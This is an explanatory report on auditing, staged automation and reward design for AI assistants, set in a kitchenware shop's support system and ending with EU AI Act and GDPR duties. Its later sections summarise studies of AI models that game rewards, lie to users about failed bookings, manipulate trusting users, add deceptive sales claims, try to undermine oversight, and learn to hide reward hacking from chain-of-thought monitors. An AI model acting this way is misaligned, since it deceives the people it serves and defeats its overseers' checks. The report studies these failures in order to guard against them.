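*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a company audits cases because they look uncertain and then averages the results, the average can stay wrong however many cases it audits. The company can correct this by giving every case some chance of an audit, recording that chance and weighting the results accordingly.

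Suppose the shop's assistant handles 10,000 cases in a month, and 1,000 of them look risky. The shop audits a random 20% of the risky cases and 2% of the others:

| Group | Cases | Audited | Errors found | Each error stands for | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1,000 | 200 | 30 | 5 cases | 150 |
| Other | 9,000 | 180 | 2 | 50 cases | 100 |

The plain average is 32 errors in 380 audits, or 8.4%. The weighted estimate is 250 errors in 10,000 cases, or 2.5%. Two-fifths of all errors are probably among cases that looked safe, but this part of the estimate is very rough because the audits found only two errors there.

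An earlier version of *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* works out how to divide a fixed number of audits among groups. The audit rate in each group should be proportional to the square root of the variance of the judge's errors. If that variance is five times as high in one group as in another, the company should audit the first group a little more than twice as often.

Pinterest has run a similar system every day for over a year to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system picks risky and widely viewed items more often, then corrects for this in the estimate. For the same number of labels, it finds 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. An AI judge labels the sample, and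 people check a random part of it each day. Pinterest uses a judge for a new rule only after the judge's labels come close enough to the majority verdict of three people.

Concentrating too heavily on risky items makes the estimate less precise. When the team gave the risk score far more weight than usual in a simulation, the margin of error almost tripled, because a few low-risk items then had a large effect on the estimate.

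### What 300 clean audits prove

Suppose the shop audits 300 random automated cases and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of finding no errors in 300 cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest error rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. The shop can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. This is the same exact bound that Jung and colleagues use to set thresholds. With one error in 300, it rises to about 1.6%. To get the bound down to 0.1%, the shop would need about 3,000 audits without an error.

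Whether 1% is good enough depends on the number of cases and the cost of each mistake. If the assistant sends 10,000 refunds a year and each mistake costs $40, a 1% error rate means 100 mistakes a year, costing $4,000 in total. The bound covers only the kinds of case that the shop sampled, so refunds need their own audit.

The shop has to choose the number of audits beforehand. The calculation no longer holds if the shop restarts the count after an error and stops at the first run of 300 clean cases. Ao and colleagues provide wider confidence intervals that stay valid even if a company checks the results continuously and stops whenever it likes.

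Rare serious errors barely change the average quality score, so evaluators should record them separately. T-Tech's daily sample of 400 chats measures the average to within about three points. If one chat in 500 lost all 100 points, the average would fall by only 0.2 points, which nobody would notice.

### When to advance and when to go back

T-Tech divides its traffic by type of issue and trains a separate policy and critic for each. One type can be automated while another is still in copilot mode, and rare types stay in that mode until operators have supplied enough feedback. For each type, T-Tech tracks the estimated precision of critical actions, how often operators reject the final step or have to repair earlier ones, customer satisfaction, and how often customers come back. If any of these crosses its limit, the system switches that type back to copilot mode. Operators then approve critical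 actions again, which produces new feedback. T-Tech retrains the policy and critic on recent data and resets the threshold before it restarts automation.

Some changes need a response before the results get worse. T-Tech checks its logs every day for buttons and fields that are new to the policy, and simple rules stop a session that keeps repeating the same steps.

Companies can also limit the damage by starting with a small share of traffic. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a service that sends 1–5% of traffic to each new version while staff watch error rates, customer ratings and how often the agent passes a conversation to a person.

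The kitchenware shop could combine these practices in rules like the following, applied separately to refunds, deliveries and other types of request:

| Step | Advance when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|
| Logging to copilot | The records cover a full business cycle, and the policy usually proposes what staff did in cases kept out of training | Staff spend longer correcting proposals than they would spend working alone |
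| Copilot to calibration | The upper bound on the error rate above the threshold is within the target | Audits show precision below the target |
| Calibration to automation on 5% of traffic | Staff seldom reject the final step, and 300 random audits show no serious error | An audit finds a serious error, or complaints or repeat contacts pass their limit |
| 5% of traffic to all of it | Errors, complaints and repeat contacts stay within their limits for an agreed period | Any of them passes its limit, or the refund rules change |

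The shop should write down the limits before it starts, because a manager who has already counted the savings may excuse a bad week. Work can return to people automatically, as it does at T-Tech, since a false alarm takes only some staff time. A person should decide whether to automate more, because a mistake there reaches customers.

Going back to an earlier stage also requires enough staff. Based on T-Tech's tests, restoring the final confirmation would raise operator time from 150 to 188 seconds per customer, or 25%. Returning from selective automation to operators alone would raise it from 139 to 227 seconds, or 63%. A company that had cut its support team to match the lower figure could not make that change in a day, however quickly it detected the fault.

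## What happens when a model is trained hard against an automated reward

Audits and thresholds limit what a model does in use, but training also needs a limit. Once software does the scoring, a company can train against the same reward for as long as it likes at little cost, but past some point more training makes the model worse. In 2022, OpenAI researchers set out to measure where that point lies.

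### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges, because having people judge outputs from every stage of many training runs would have been very expensive. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

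The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. The gain in true reward, meaning the gold model's score, followed the formula

true reward = d(a − bd)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the outputs from those of the starting model. It is the square root of the KL divergence, the quantity that a KL penalty holds down. Picking the best of 4 answers gives a d of about 0.8, and picking the best of 1,000 gives about 2.4. The constant a describes how quickly true reward rises at first, and b how quickly the reward model's errors eat into the gain. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the results are:

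| d | True reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

True reward peaks at d = a / 2b, which is 5. At a d of 10, all of the gain is gone, although the small model's score keeps rising. These values only illustrate the shape of the curve, since reaching a d of 5 this way would take about 200 billion answers to every prompt. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on up to 1,000 answers and then used it to predict results for up to 60,000, where d is about 3.2. For a weaker reward model, b might be 0.25, and true reward would peak at a d of 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers.

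The team found a slightly different curve for reinforcement learning, d(a − b log d), with its own values of a and b. Reinforcement learning also moves the policy further from the starting model for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

Random errors in the reward model, like those of an AI judge, would slow the gain in true quality but not reverse it. If true quality and the errors are both normally distributed with the same spread, every 2 extra points of score bring 1 extra point of quality on average. True reward probably falls only when the highest-scoring answers share something that the reward model overrates, such as the repeated apologies in answer B.

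Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. The popular KL penalty worked much like stopping early, since true reward at any given distance from the starting model was about the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports somewhat better results for the penalty. Training with it raised a 3-billion-parameter model's win rate from 26.3% to 52.8%, though penalising steep gradients instead did better still.

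### What later work confirmed and revised

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model to exploit.

Gao's team could not say exactly how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an answer. The largest achievable gain grows roughly in line with

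√ min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, or d². The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If that is log M, letting the policy move further brings no more improvement and risks over-optimisation. In the simplest version of this law, going from 3,000 comparisons to 30,000 raises the possible gain by only about 13%. The shop would therefore get little from buying many more labels of the same kind.

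The predicted effect of data closely matched the results of experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model to supply the preferences and chose among stored answers instead of training a policy, so the law still needs to be tested with human preferences and real training runs.

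A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how much a policy can safely be trained against that judge. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared AI judges of creative writing, some of which reasoned before choosing between two stories while others answered at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with the non-reasoning judges produced better policies. In one pair of runs, the policy trained with a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 and then dropped to 501, while the one trained with a non-reasoning judge peaked at 961.

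This is weak evidence against reasoning judges in general, because the two groups of judges were trained differently and the model that rated the policies was itself one that answered immediately. A follow-up with a different rater was inconclusive. The result is better evidence that a company should choose a judge by the policies it produces, a narrower point that Lee and colleagues' two prompts had already suggested.

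Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked over-optimisation during training with rubrics. They trained one model with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the same small judge that Gunjal and colleagues had used, and another with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they measured how many of the judge's newly credited criteria a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected. On medical questions, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

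The judges often gave full credit to replies that met only half of a two-part criterion. In the shop's case, a reply that only asked for the order number might pass a criterion that also required it to explain the one-year rule.

The weak judge's scores were highest at or near the end of training, even though the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A team that watched only the training reward would have released a worse model than the one it already had, much as Meta's team did with version 12. This is the reason to keep a held-out check that is never part of the reward. Mahmoud's team used AI judges, which agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. Meta's advertising team used a small set of human comparisons. Either would work for the shop, provided nobody trains on the results.

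In all these studies a model defined the "true" reward, which leaves their results open to question. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) instead uses tasks whose rules exist as computer code, so a program can score every output exactly. The study trained a model against deliberately weakened checkers and used the exact program to measure its true reward. The model padded its answers and inflated its citations. In every replication run it earned less true reward than a model trained on the exact score, and in most runs the difference was statistically significant.

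### Learning which users to manipulate

A model trained on users' approval can raise its reward by giving better answers or by manipulating the users. The needless farewells from Meta's model did little damage, but *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that the results can be much worse.

Researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, collecting new conversations in each round. In one task, a user asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users reacted badly when the model admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another task, users talked about harmful habits, and the model learned to encourage the habit in users who approved of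 such replies.

The model did so even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. It identified those users from clues about their character and gave everyone else sensible advice. Such behaviour is easy to miss. If 2% of the shop's customers are this trusting, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none of them. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity also found no difference between the original model and the one trained with such users as 2% of the total.

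The obvious remedies did poorly. Williams and colleagues first mixed in ordinary safety data, up to three-quarters of the training data. The harmful advice hardly decreased, but the model did better on safety tests, so it looked safer than it was. They then had an AI judge remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This worked better in some tasks, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of travelling, which the judge was less likely to catch.

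These users were language models told how to react, and the team calls one of its four set-ups unrealistic. The experiment shows what training on approval can produce, but not how often it would happen with real customers.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments, or lead the user to act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases received more thumbs-up than average.

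The study is observational, so it does not show that training on approval caused any of this. People who rate conversations are also unusual, as the shop's thumbs showed. But if a company used these ratings as a reward, it would reward the replies that Sharma's team worries about. A preference model that Anthropic had trained to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness also sometimes gave such replies the higher score, so replacing the thumbs with a learned reward would not fully solve the problem.

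When a reply makes a claim about the company's own systems, a better remedy is to check the claim automatically. The shop can have a program compare "your refund is on its way" with the payment records and heavily penalize a false statement, however pleased the customer was. Personal advice can't be checked against records like this, which is a reason to leave approval out of the reward entirely in those conversations.

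### Winning simulated customers by deceiving them

Sales seem a safer target than approval, because a sale is what the business wants. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when models compete for them. (The title refers to an essay about competition that leaves everyone worse off.)

El and Zou had a model write two sales pitches for the same electronic product from its Amazon description. Twenty customers simulated by GPT-4o mini explained what they thought of the pitches and chose one. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version of the method, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. They ran the same experiment with election messages and social media posts, and instructed all the models to stay truthful.

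The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. These results all come from the method that used the customers' comments. The second column shows how far the trained model's win rate against the original exceeded 50%.

| Task and model | Gain in wins, points | Misleading or false before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
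| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The sales result is the weakest. Assuming one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, Llama's misleading pitches rose from about 23 to 27, which could easily be chance. Qwen's rose proportionally more, although it won hardly any extra customers. The social media result is much clearer for Qwen, whose false posts rose from about 17 before training to 49 after, but Llama's false posts became less common. The rate rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across both methods and all five kinds of misconduct that the team measured. Those comparisons overlap, so they are weaker evidence than 18 separate findings would be, but together they make a general tendency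 likely.

The damage came from small additions, such as one trained model's description of a watch case as soft silicone, a material the product description never mentioned. A customer can't check that before buying, and nobody in this experiment returned the case afterwards. The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people, who chose the trained Llama model's product text over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). El and Zou did not test whether these people would have minded the inaccuracies.

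Telling the model to be truthful is a weak defence if the shop rewards it only for sales. The shop needs a second reward that measures something different, such as whether the product data supports every claim. A small penalty for a false claim would not be enough if the claim sells well, so the shop should give any pitch with an unsupported claim a score of zero.

Some evidence from coding suggests that penalties of this kind work. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a penalty for detected cheating let real performance recover and keep improving. It also cut the rate of cheating from 38% to 15% on one set of programming problems not used in training. But a penalty can only act on what the check detects, and the filtered assistant in the booking experiment found something that its judge did not detect.

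### From reward hacking to wider misconduct

As far as Cursor has reported, Composer's tricks for avoiding penalties did no harm beyond wasting its users' time. The more serious worry is that a model rewarded for cheating on one kind of task will start to misbehave on others.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported such an effect in models trained on coding tasks with exploitable flaws. As *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the result, models that learned to collect the reward without doing the work also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and tried to undermine oversight, none of which they had been trained to do.

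Jose and Stastny then independently reproduced the effect with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 103 coding problems. They tested the trained models with an automated auditor and with two office scenarios, one of which gave the model a chance to frame a colleague. Misconduct rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in training runs where it never learned to cheat.

One remedy is to change the instructions during training. When Jose and Stastny told the model that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this case, it still cheated, but it scored about as well on the misconduct tests as models that had never cheated. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which studied the remedy in ordinary fine-tuning, suggests that training puts less pressure on the model to adopt a behaviour as a general habit when the instructions already call for it.

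The evidence for this remedy is mixed. The UK AI Security Institute tried to replicate the result on other models and found no measurable benefit. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that anyone can still get the unwanted behaviour by explicitly asking for it. In *Countdown-Code*, changed instructions, penalties and filtered training data each reduced cheating to below 20%, but penalties and filtering preserved more of the model's real ability than changed instructions did.

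Jose and Stastny also trained the model beforehand on about 56,000 artificial documents meant to teach it that reward hacking can be compatible with good behaviour. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without training on the documents. A company therefore can't rely on a model's stated attitudes to predict how further training will change its behaviour.

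Learned cheating does not always spread to other misconduct. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking. The model scored 0% on the study's main test of misconduct, although it showed some bad behaviour elsewhere and internal changes that might serve as an early warning. Jose and Stastny's set-up made cheating unusually likely, because the problems had faulty tests and the model received hints about the flaws. Neither experiment shows how often cheating would spread after ordinary business training, such as when a model learns to leave invoice fields blank.

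A company can repair its grader without settling that question. When Jose and Stastny repaired the flaws in their tasks, the model had nothing to exploit, and the misconduct did not develop. The repair is worthwhile anyway, because a model that cheats on a task is not doing the work.

### When nobody corrects the loop

All the faults so far can arise in a single training run. Another danger, which can be called closed-loop drift, builds up over many runs when a company automates every source of feedback. The written standard goes out of date, the model's outputs become the next round's training data, and nobody brings in outside information.

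Suppose the kettle's maker extends its guarantee from one year to two, and nobody updates the shop's rubric. Of the next 1,000 questions about the guarantee, 200 concern kettles in their second year. The assistant wrongly turns all 200 customers away. The AI judge applies the old rubric and gives full marks to all 1,000 replies, although only 800 are right. The shop then uses the top-scoring replies to train the next assistant and update the judge, and both learn the old rule again.

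The system's metrics all look excellent. The judge's verdicts match the policy's answers, the reward is at its maximum, and the new version passes its tests because they came from the same archive. Customers with second-year kettles may give up asking, so later data would contain fewer of the cases that could reveal the mistake. Adding a second judge helps only if it has information about the new guarantee, and judges share many errors even when they come from different companies.

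Yet an employee could easily find the fault by comparing 50 random replies with the maker's current guarantee. About ten would be wrong, and the chance of finding no errors would be roughly one in 70,000. The employee would have to use the maker's terms, because checking against the shop's own rubric would repeat the error.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a nearly closed loop, in which a model learned maths from its own judgment of its answers, without an answer key. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. The researchers then averaged the model's judgment with those of three other models. This made the reward steadier, but accuracy still eventually fell. Combining several rewards therefore gives less protection than it seems to, unless at least one of them is based on the facts.

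Fresh labels do more to reduce over-optimisation. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model over four rounds. In each round, they used a larger reward model in place of people to label the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, then trained a new reward model on those labels. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

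Training the reward model on all the labels so far worked better than using only the newest ones or a sample. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was safest, because when the team continued from a previous round's policy that had already over-optimised, new labels often failed to correct it. The shop should therefore keep its starting model and its old labels, except any that rely on rules it has since changed.

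Wolf and colleagues supplied an outside correction in every round, so their experiment shows what the correction achieves but not how fast a loop would drift without one. The drift could be fast, since the preference model in Meta's chat project was out of date by the next batch of data.

### Human raters reward flattery too

Human feedback has the same weaknesses, so these failures don't mean that people should go back to scoring everything. Williams and colleagues cite research from 2023 which suggests that training on human feedback may contribute to models' habit of confirming what users already believe, and an experiment from 2024 in which such training taught models to mislead raters about factual and coding questions. A program that runs the code, however, will fail a wrong answer no matter how persuasive the explanation is.

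Automation can therefore improve a reward. The clearest evidence is that the weak judge in Mahmoud's experiments gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one. AI judges and hired raters also have an advantage over customers, because the model normally has no information about who will score its answer. It therefore can't single out the most trusting of them, as the assistant did with 2% of its users, though it can still learn tricks that work on the typical judge.

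However, a stronger judge does not fix a poor rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked leading models to compare a model's replies from before and after it was trained with the strong judge. These models preferred the trained model's replies when they were shown the rubric, but the original model's when they were not. Training had made the replies more complete, which the rubric rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. The shop's staff should therefore read some replies without the rubric and ask only whether they would have sent them.

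## Release decisions, monitoring and legal duties that stay with people

OpenAI staff do much the same before each ChatGPT update. They talk to the new model and judge, partly by feel, whether its replies are helpful and respectful. In April 2025 some of them thought an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, was slightly off. The company released it anyway because its test results looked good, and began withdrawing it four days later.

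### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update combined several changes that had each looked useful alone, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). These changes included better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, fresher data, and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The offline tests went well, and in A/B tests the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Testers who had doubts mostly worried about tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, but none of its release tests measured it.

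OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering people, confirming their doubts, and encouraging anger and impulsive decisions. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the incident.

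OpenAI knows first-hand what it added, tested and decided, but it is less sure why the model changed and calls its explanation an early assessment. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs reward probably made the shift worse. Memory increased sycophancy in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a general effect. The thumbs reward is a likely cause of the sycophancy, but how much it contributed is unknown because neither account describes a version trained without it. Meta's experiment with Love reactions was a better test of a single reward's effect, because its three versions differed only in the weight of that reward.

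OpenAI then promised to block releases over faults such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to test for sycophancy, improve its offline and A/B tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and check more closely whether models follow its Model Spec. It planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

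OpenAI acted on at least part of this. The GPT-5 system card, a safety document from August 2025, reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main model, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the lower score is weaker evidence than a result from a test not used in training. The promise to block releases is harder to check, because outsiders rarely learn about versions that companies decide not to release.

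### When the release test measures the reward

OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. The company had trained its April update partly to earn thumbs-up, so the update was likely to do well in these tests whether or not the model had improved.

Suppose one in five of the shop's new versions has a serious fault. A test unrelated to the reward passes 90% of sound versions and 30% of faulty ones, so a version that passes has about an 8% chance of being faulty. Now suppose the test measures what training was meant to increase, and the fault helps increase it, as flattery increases thumbs-up ratings. This test might pass 90% of sound versions and 95% of faulty ones, so a version that passes would have about a 21% chance of being faulty, slightly above the 20% chance before the test.

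An objection from experienced staff can be much more informative. If they object to 60% of faulty versions and 20% of sound ones, an objection to a version that has passed the second test raises the chance of a fault to about 44%. These percentages are invented, and OpenAI had no such figures available, but they show how a vague complaint from a few people can reasonably outweigh a favourable result from thousands of users.

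Testing each complaint is better than letting every complaint block a release, since experienced testers nearly always dislike something. Suppose one of the shop's staff finds the new assistant too eager to agree. The shop could write 200 messages in which the customer is wrong about the guarantee and send them to both versions. If the old version accepts the mistake 12 times and the new one 30 times, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the shop has a reason to delay the release. OpenAI could have run a similar comparison in April 2025, although its testers didn't complain directly about sycophancy.

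### A release gate for the shop

A release gate is a set of checks that a new version must pass before it reaches all customers. The shop's gate could start with a few hundred stored messages not used in training, with answers that staff have checked against the current refund rules. It should test for every fault that staff have worried about, even if no version has shown it yet. It will also need new messages from time to time, because a team that picks the best of many versions on the same test gradually fits its choices to that test.

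Next, a few support staff spend a day using the new version as if they were customers. They should not see its scores first, because a good score could make them doubt their own impressions. They write down anything that bothers them, and the shop investigates each point before going on.

The new version then gets a small share of real conversations. This works much better for large companies than for small ones. One percent of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 would have been 5 million people, probably enough for complaints about flattery to appear within days. If the shop's assistant handles 10,000 conversations a month and the new version gets 5% of them, it will handle 500 a month. A fault that leads to one complaint in every 2,000 conversations would then take four months on average to produce its first complaint. A small business therefore has to rely more on tests and on staff who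 read the conversations.

The shop can decide when to stop the rollout by reusing its limits on complaints and repeat contacts and adding a limit on refunds that staff had to reverse. None of these measures is part of the reward. Meta used another kind of stop condition, a ceiling on its character chatbot's win rate, because it treated an unusually large improvement as a warning.

Stopping is only useful if the shop can restore the old version quickly. It should keep that version ready to run, along with its instructions and settings, and practise the switch. Switching back won't reverse refunds already paid or remove the feedback archived while the withdrawn version was running. If users gave a sycophantic model many thumbs-up over a weekend, training on those records could bring back the same fault, so the shop should mark data from a withdrawn version and leave it out of the reward.

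A person can't approve every version when a company releases one every five hours, as Cursor does using automatic tests. People can still choose the tests, set the limits and review the accumulated changes every week. That review is needed because ten versions that each lower quality by half a percent, too little to detect, will together lower it by about 5%.

### A penalty on written reasoning

People also need to watch training, because mistakes there can destroy evidence they would later rely on. Many current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before answering. Staff or a monitoring program can check this text for signs of reward hacking, such as a remark that the tests would be easy to fool.

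*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's reasoning during a training run at Google. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small, and no production model came out of it. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

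Of every 100 hacks at the start, the model left about 11 unmentioned. If the number of hacks grew in line with the 26% rise, there would be 126 at the end, with about 46 unmentioned, roughly four times as many as before. A manager who tracked only the suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

In a comparable run, Google calculated the penalty without the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore very likely caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run, although two runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training makes whatever precedes a low score less likely, and a model can avoid this penalty by leaving out a sentence while still earning the reward from the shortcut.

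OpenAI had seen a similar pattern in 2025. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), penalising a model's reasoning reduced its tricks but did not end them, and the model stopped writing about them. This can make monitoring much less effective. In the same research, a monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of cases in which it had quit the tests early to look successful, compared with 95% for a monitor that also read its reasoning.

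An AI judge that receives the full output, including the reasoning, can cause this fault even if nobody decided to penalise the reasoning. The shop should give its judge only the reply the customer will see and a record of the actions taken. A separate monitor can read the reasoning and report to staff, but its findings should not enter the reward. If the monitor finds that the assistant has been approving refunds without looking up the order, the programmer can change the grader to check the log for the lookup. This penalises the missing action without penalising reasoning that mentions it.

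Reading a model's reasoning is also an imperfect check. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answers to fit a planted hint but mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommend in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that companies monitor reasoning alongside other safeguards. They warn that the method may be fragile and ask developers to consider how their training decisions affect it.

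The outlook has worsened since then. In March 2026, OpenAI found in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that leading models had little control over what their reasoning revealed. In November, its researchers concluded in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. Better pretraining helps models solve problems without writing out the steps, and reinforcement learning can increase their control over what they write. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how well a monitor would work. Some models may have had this control before anyone measured it. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released before the benchmark for control existed, scores higher on it than any current model.

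### Which decisions need human oversight by law

European law regulates how an AI system affects people more closely than how a company scores it in training. The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, which it defines in two annexes. Annex III covers uses such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Annex I covers AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

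An assistant that answers questions about kettles is in neither group. If the shop sold goods on credit and used AI to assess customers' creditworthiness, that system would be high-risk. A system that used support agents' corrections to rate their performance would also be high-risk, but using the corrections only to train the assistant would not make the assistant high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them safely. People must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), requires a business that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training,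 authority and support. An employer must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The AI Act's recitals treat a significant change much like a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that the provider did not plan for and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. Routine retraining could therefore leave the exemption in place, while a new reward that changed how a system assessed loan applicants might end it.

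Article 14 concerns oversight while a system is in use, so it does not require anyone to supervise the reward. Other rules do reach the training loop:

| Rule | Main duty | Reaches training? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Provide human oversight of high-risk systems in use | No | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Manage the data for high-risk systems properly, including how people or programs label it | Yes | December 2027 or August 2028 |
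| AI Act, Article 15 | Limit harmful feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning | Yes | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Document how a general-purpose model was trained, including what it is meant to optimise | Yes | August 2025 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limit decisions about people that software makes alone | No | May 2018 |
| GDPR, Articles 5 and 6 | Have a lawful basis and a stated purpose for using personal data | Yes | May 2018 |

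None of these rules requires people to score a model's outputs. A company can replace every rater with an AI judge and still comply if it meets its duties on data, documentation and oversight in use. Article 53 applies to companies, such as OpenAI and Google, that supply general-purpose models. Under the Commission's guidelines, it also applies to a business that modifies such a model, but only if the modification is very large, so a shop that fine-tunes a small model on invoices would normally be exempt.

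The shop has some lighter duties now. It must tell customers they are dealing with an AI system unless that is obvious, and take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that countries and collective agreements can also give workers more protection than the Act does.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, the person explicitly consents, or a law allows it with suitable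 safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

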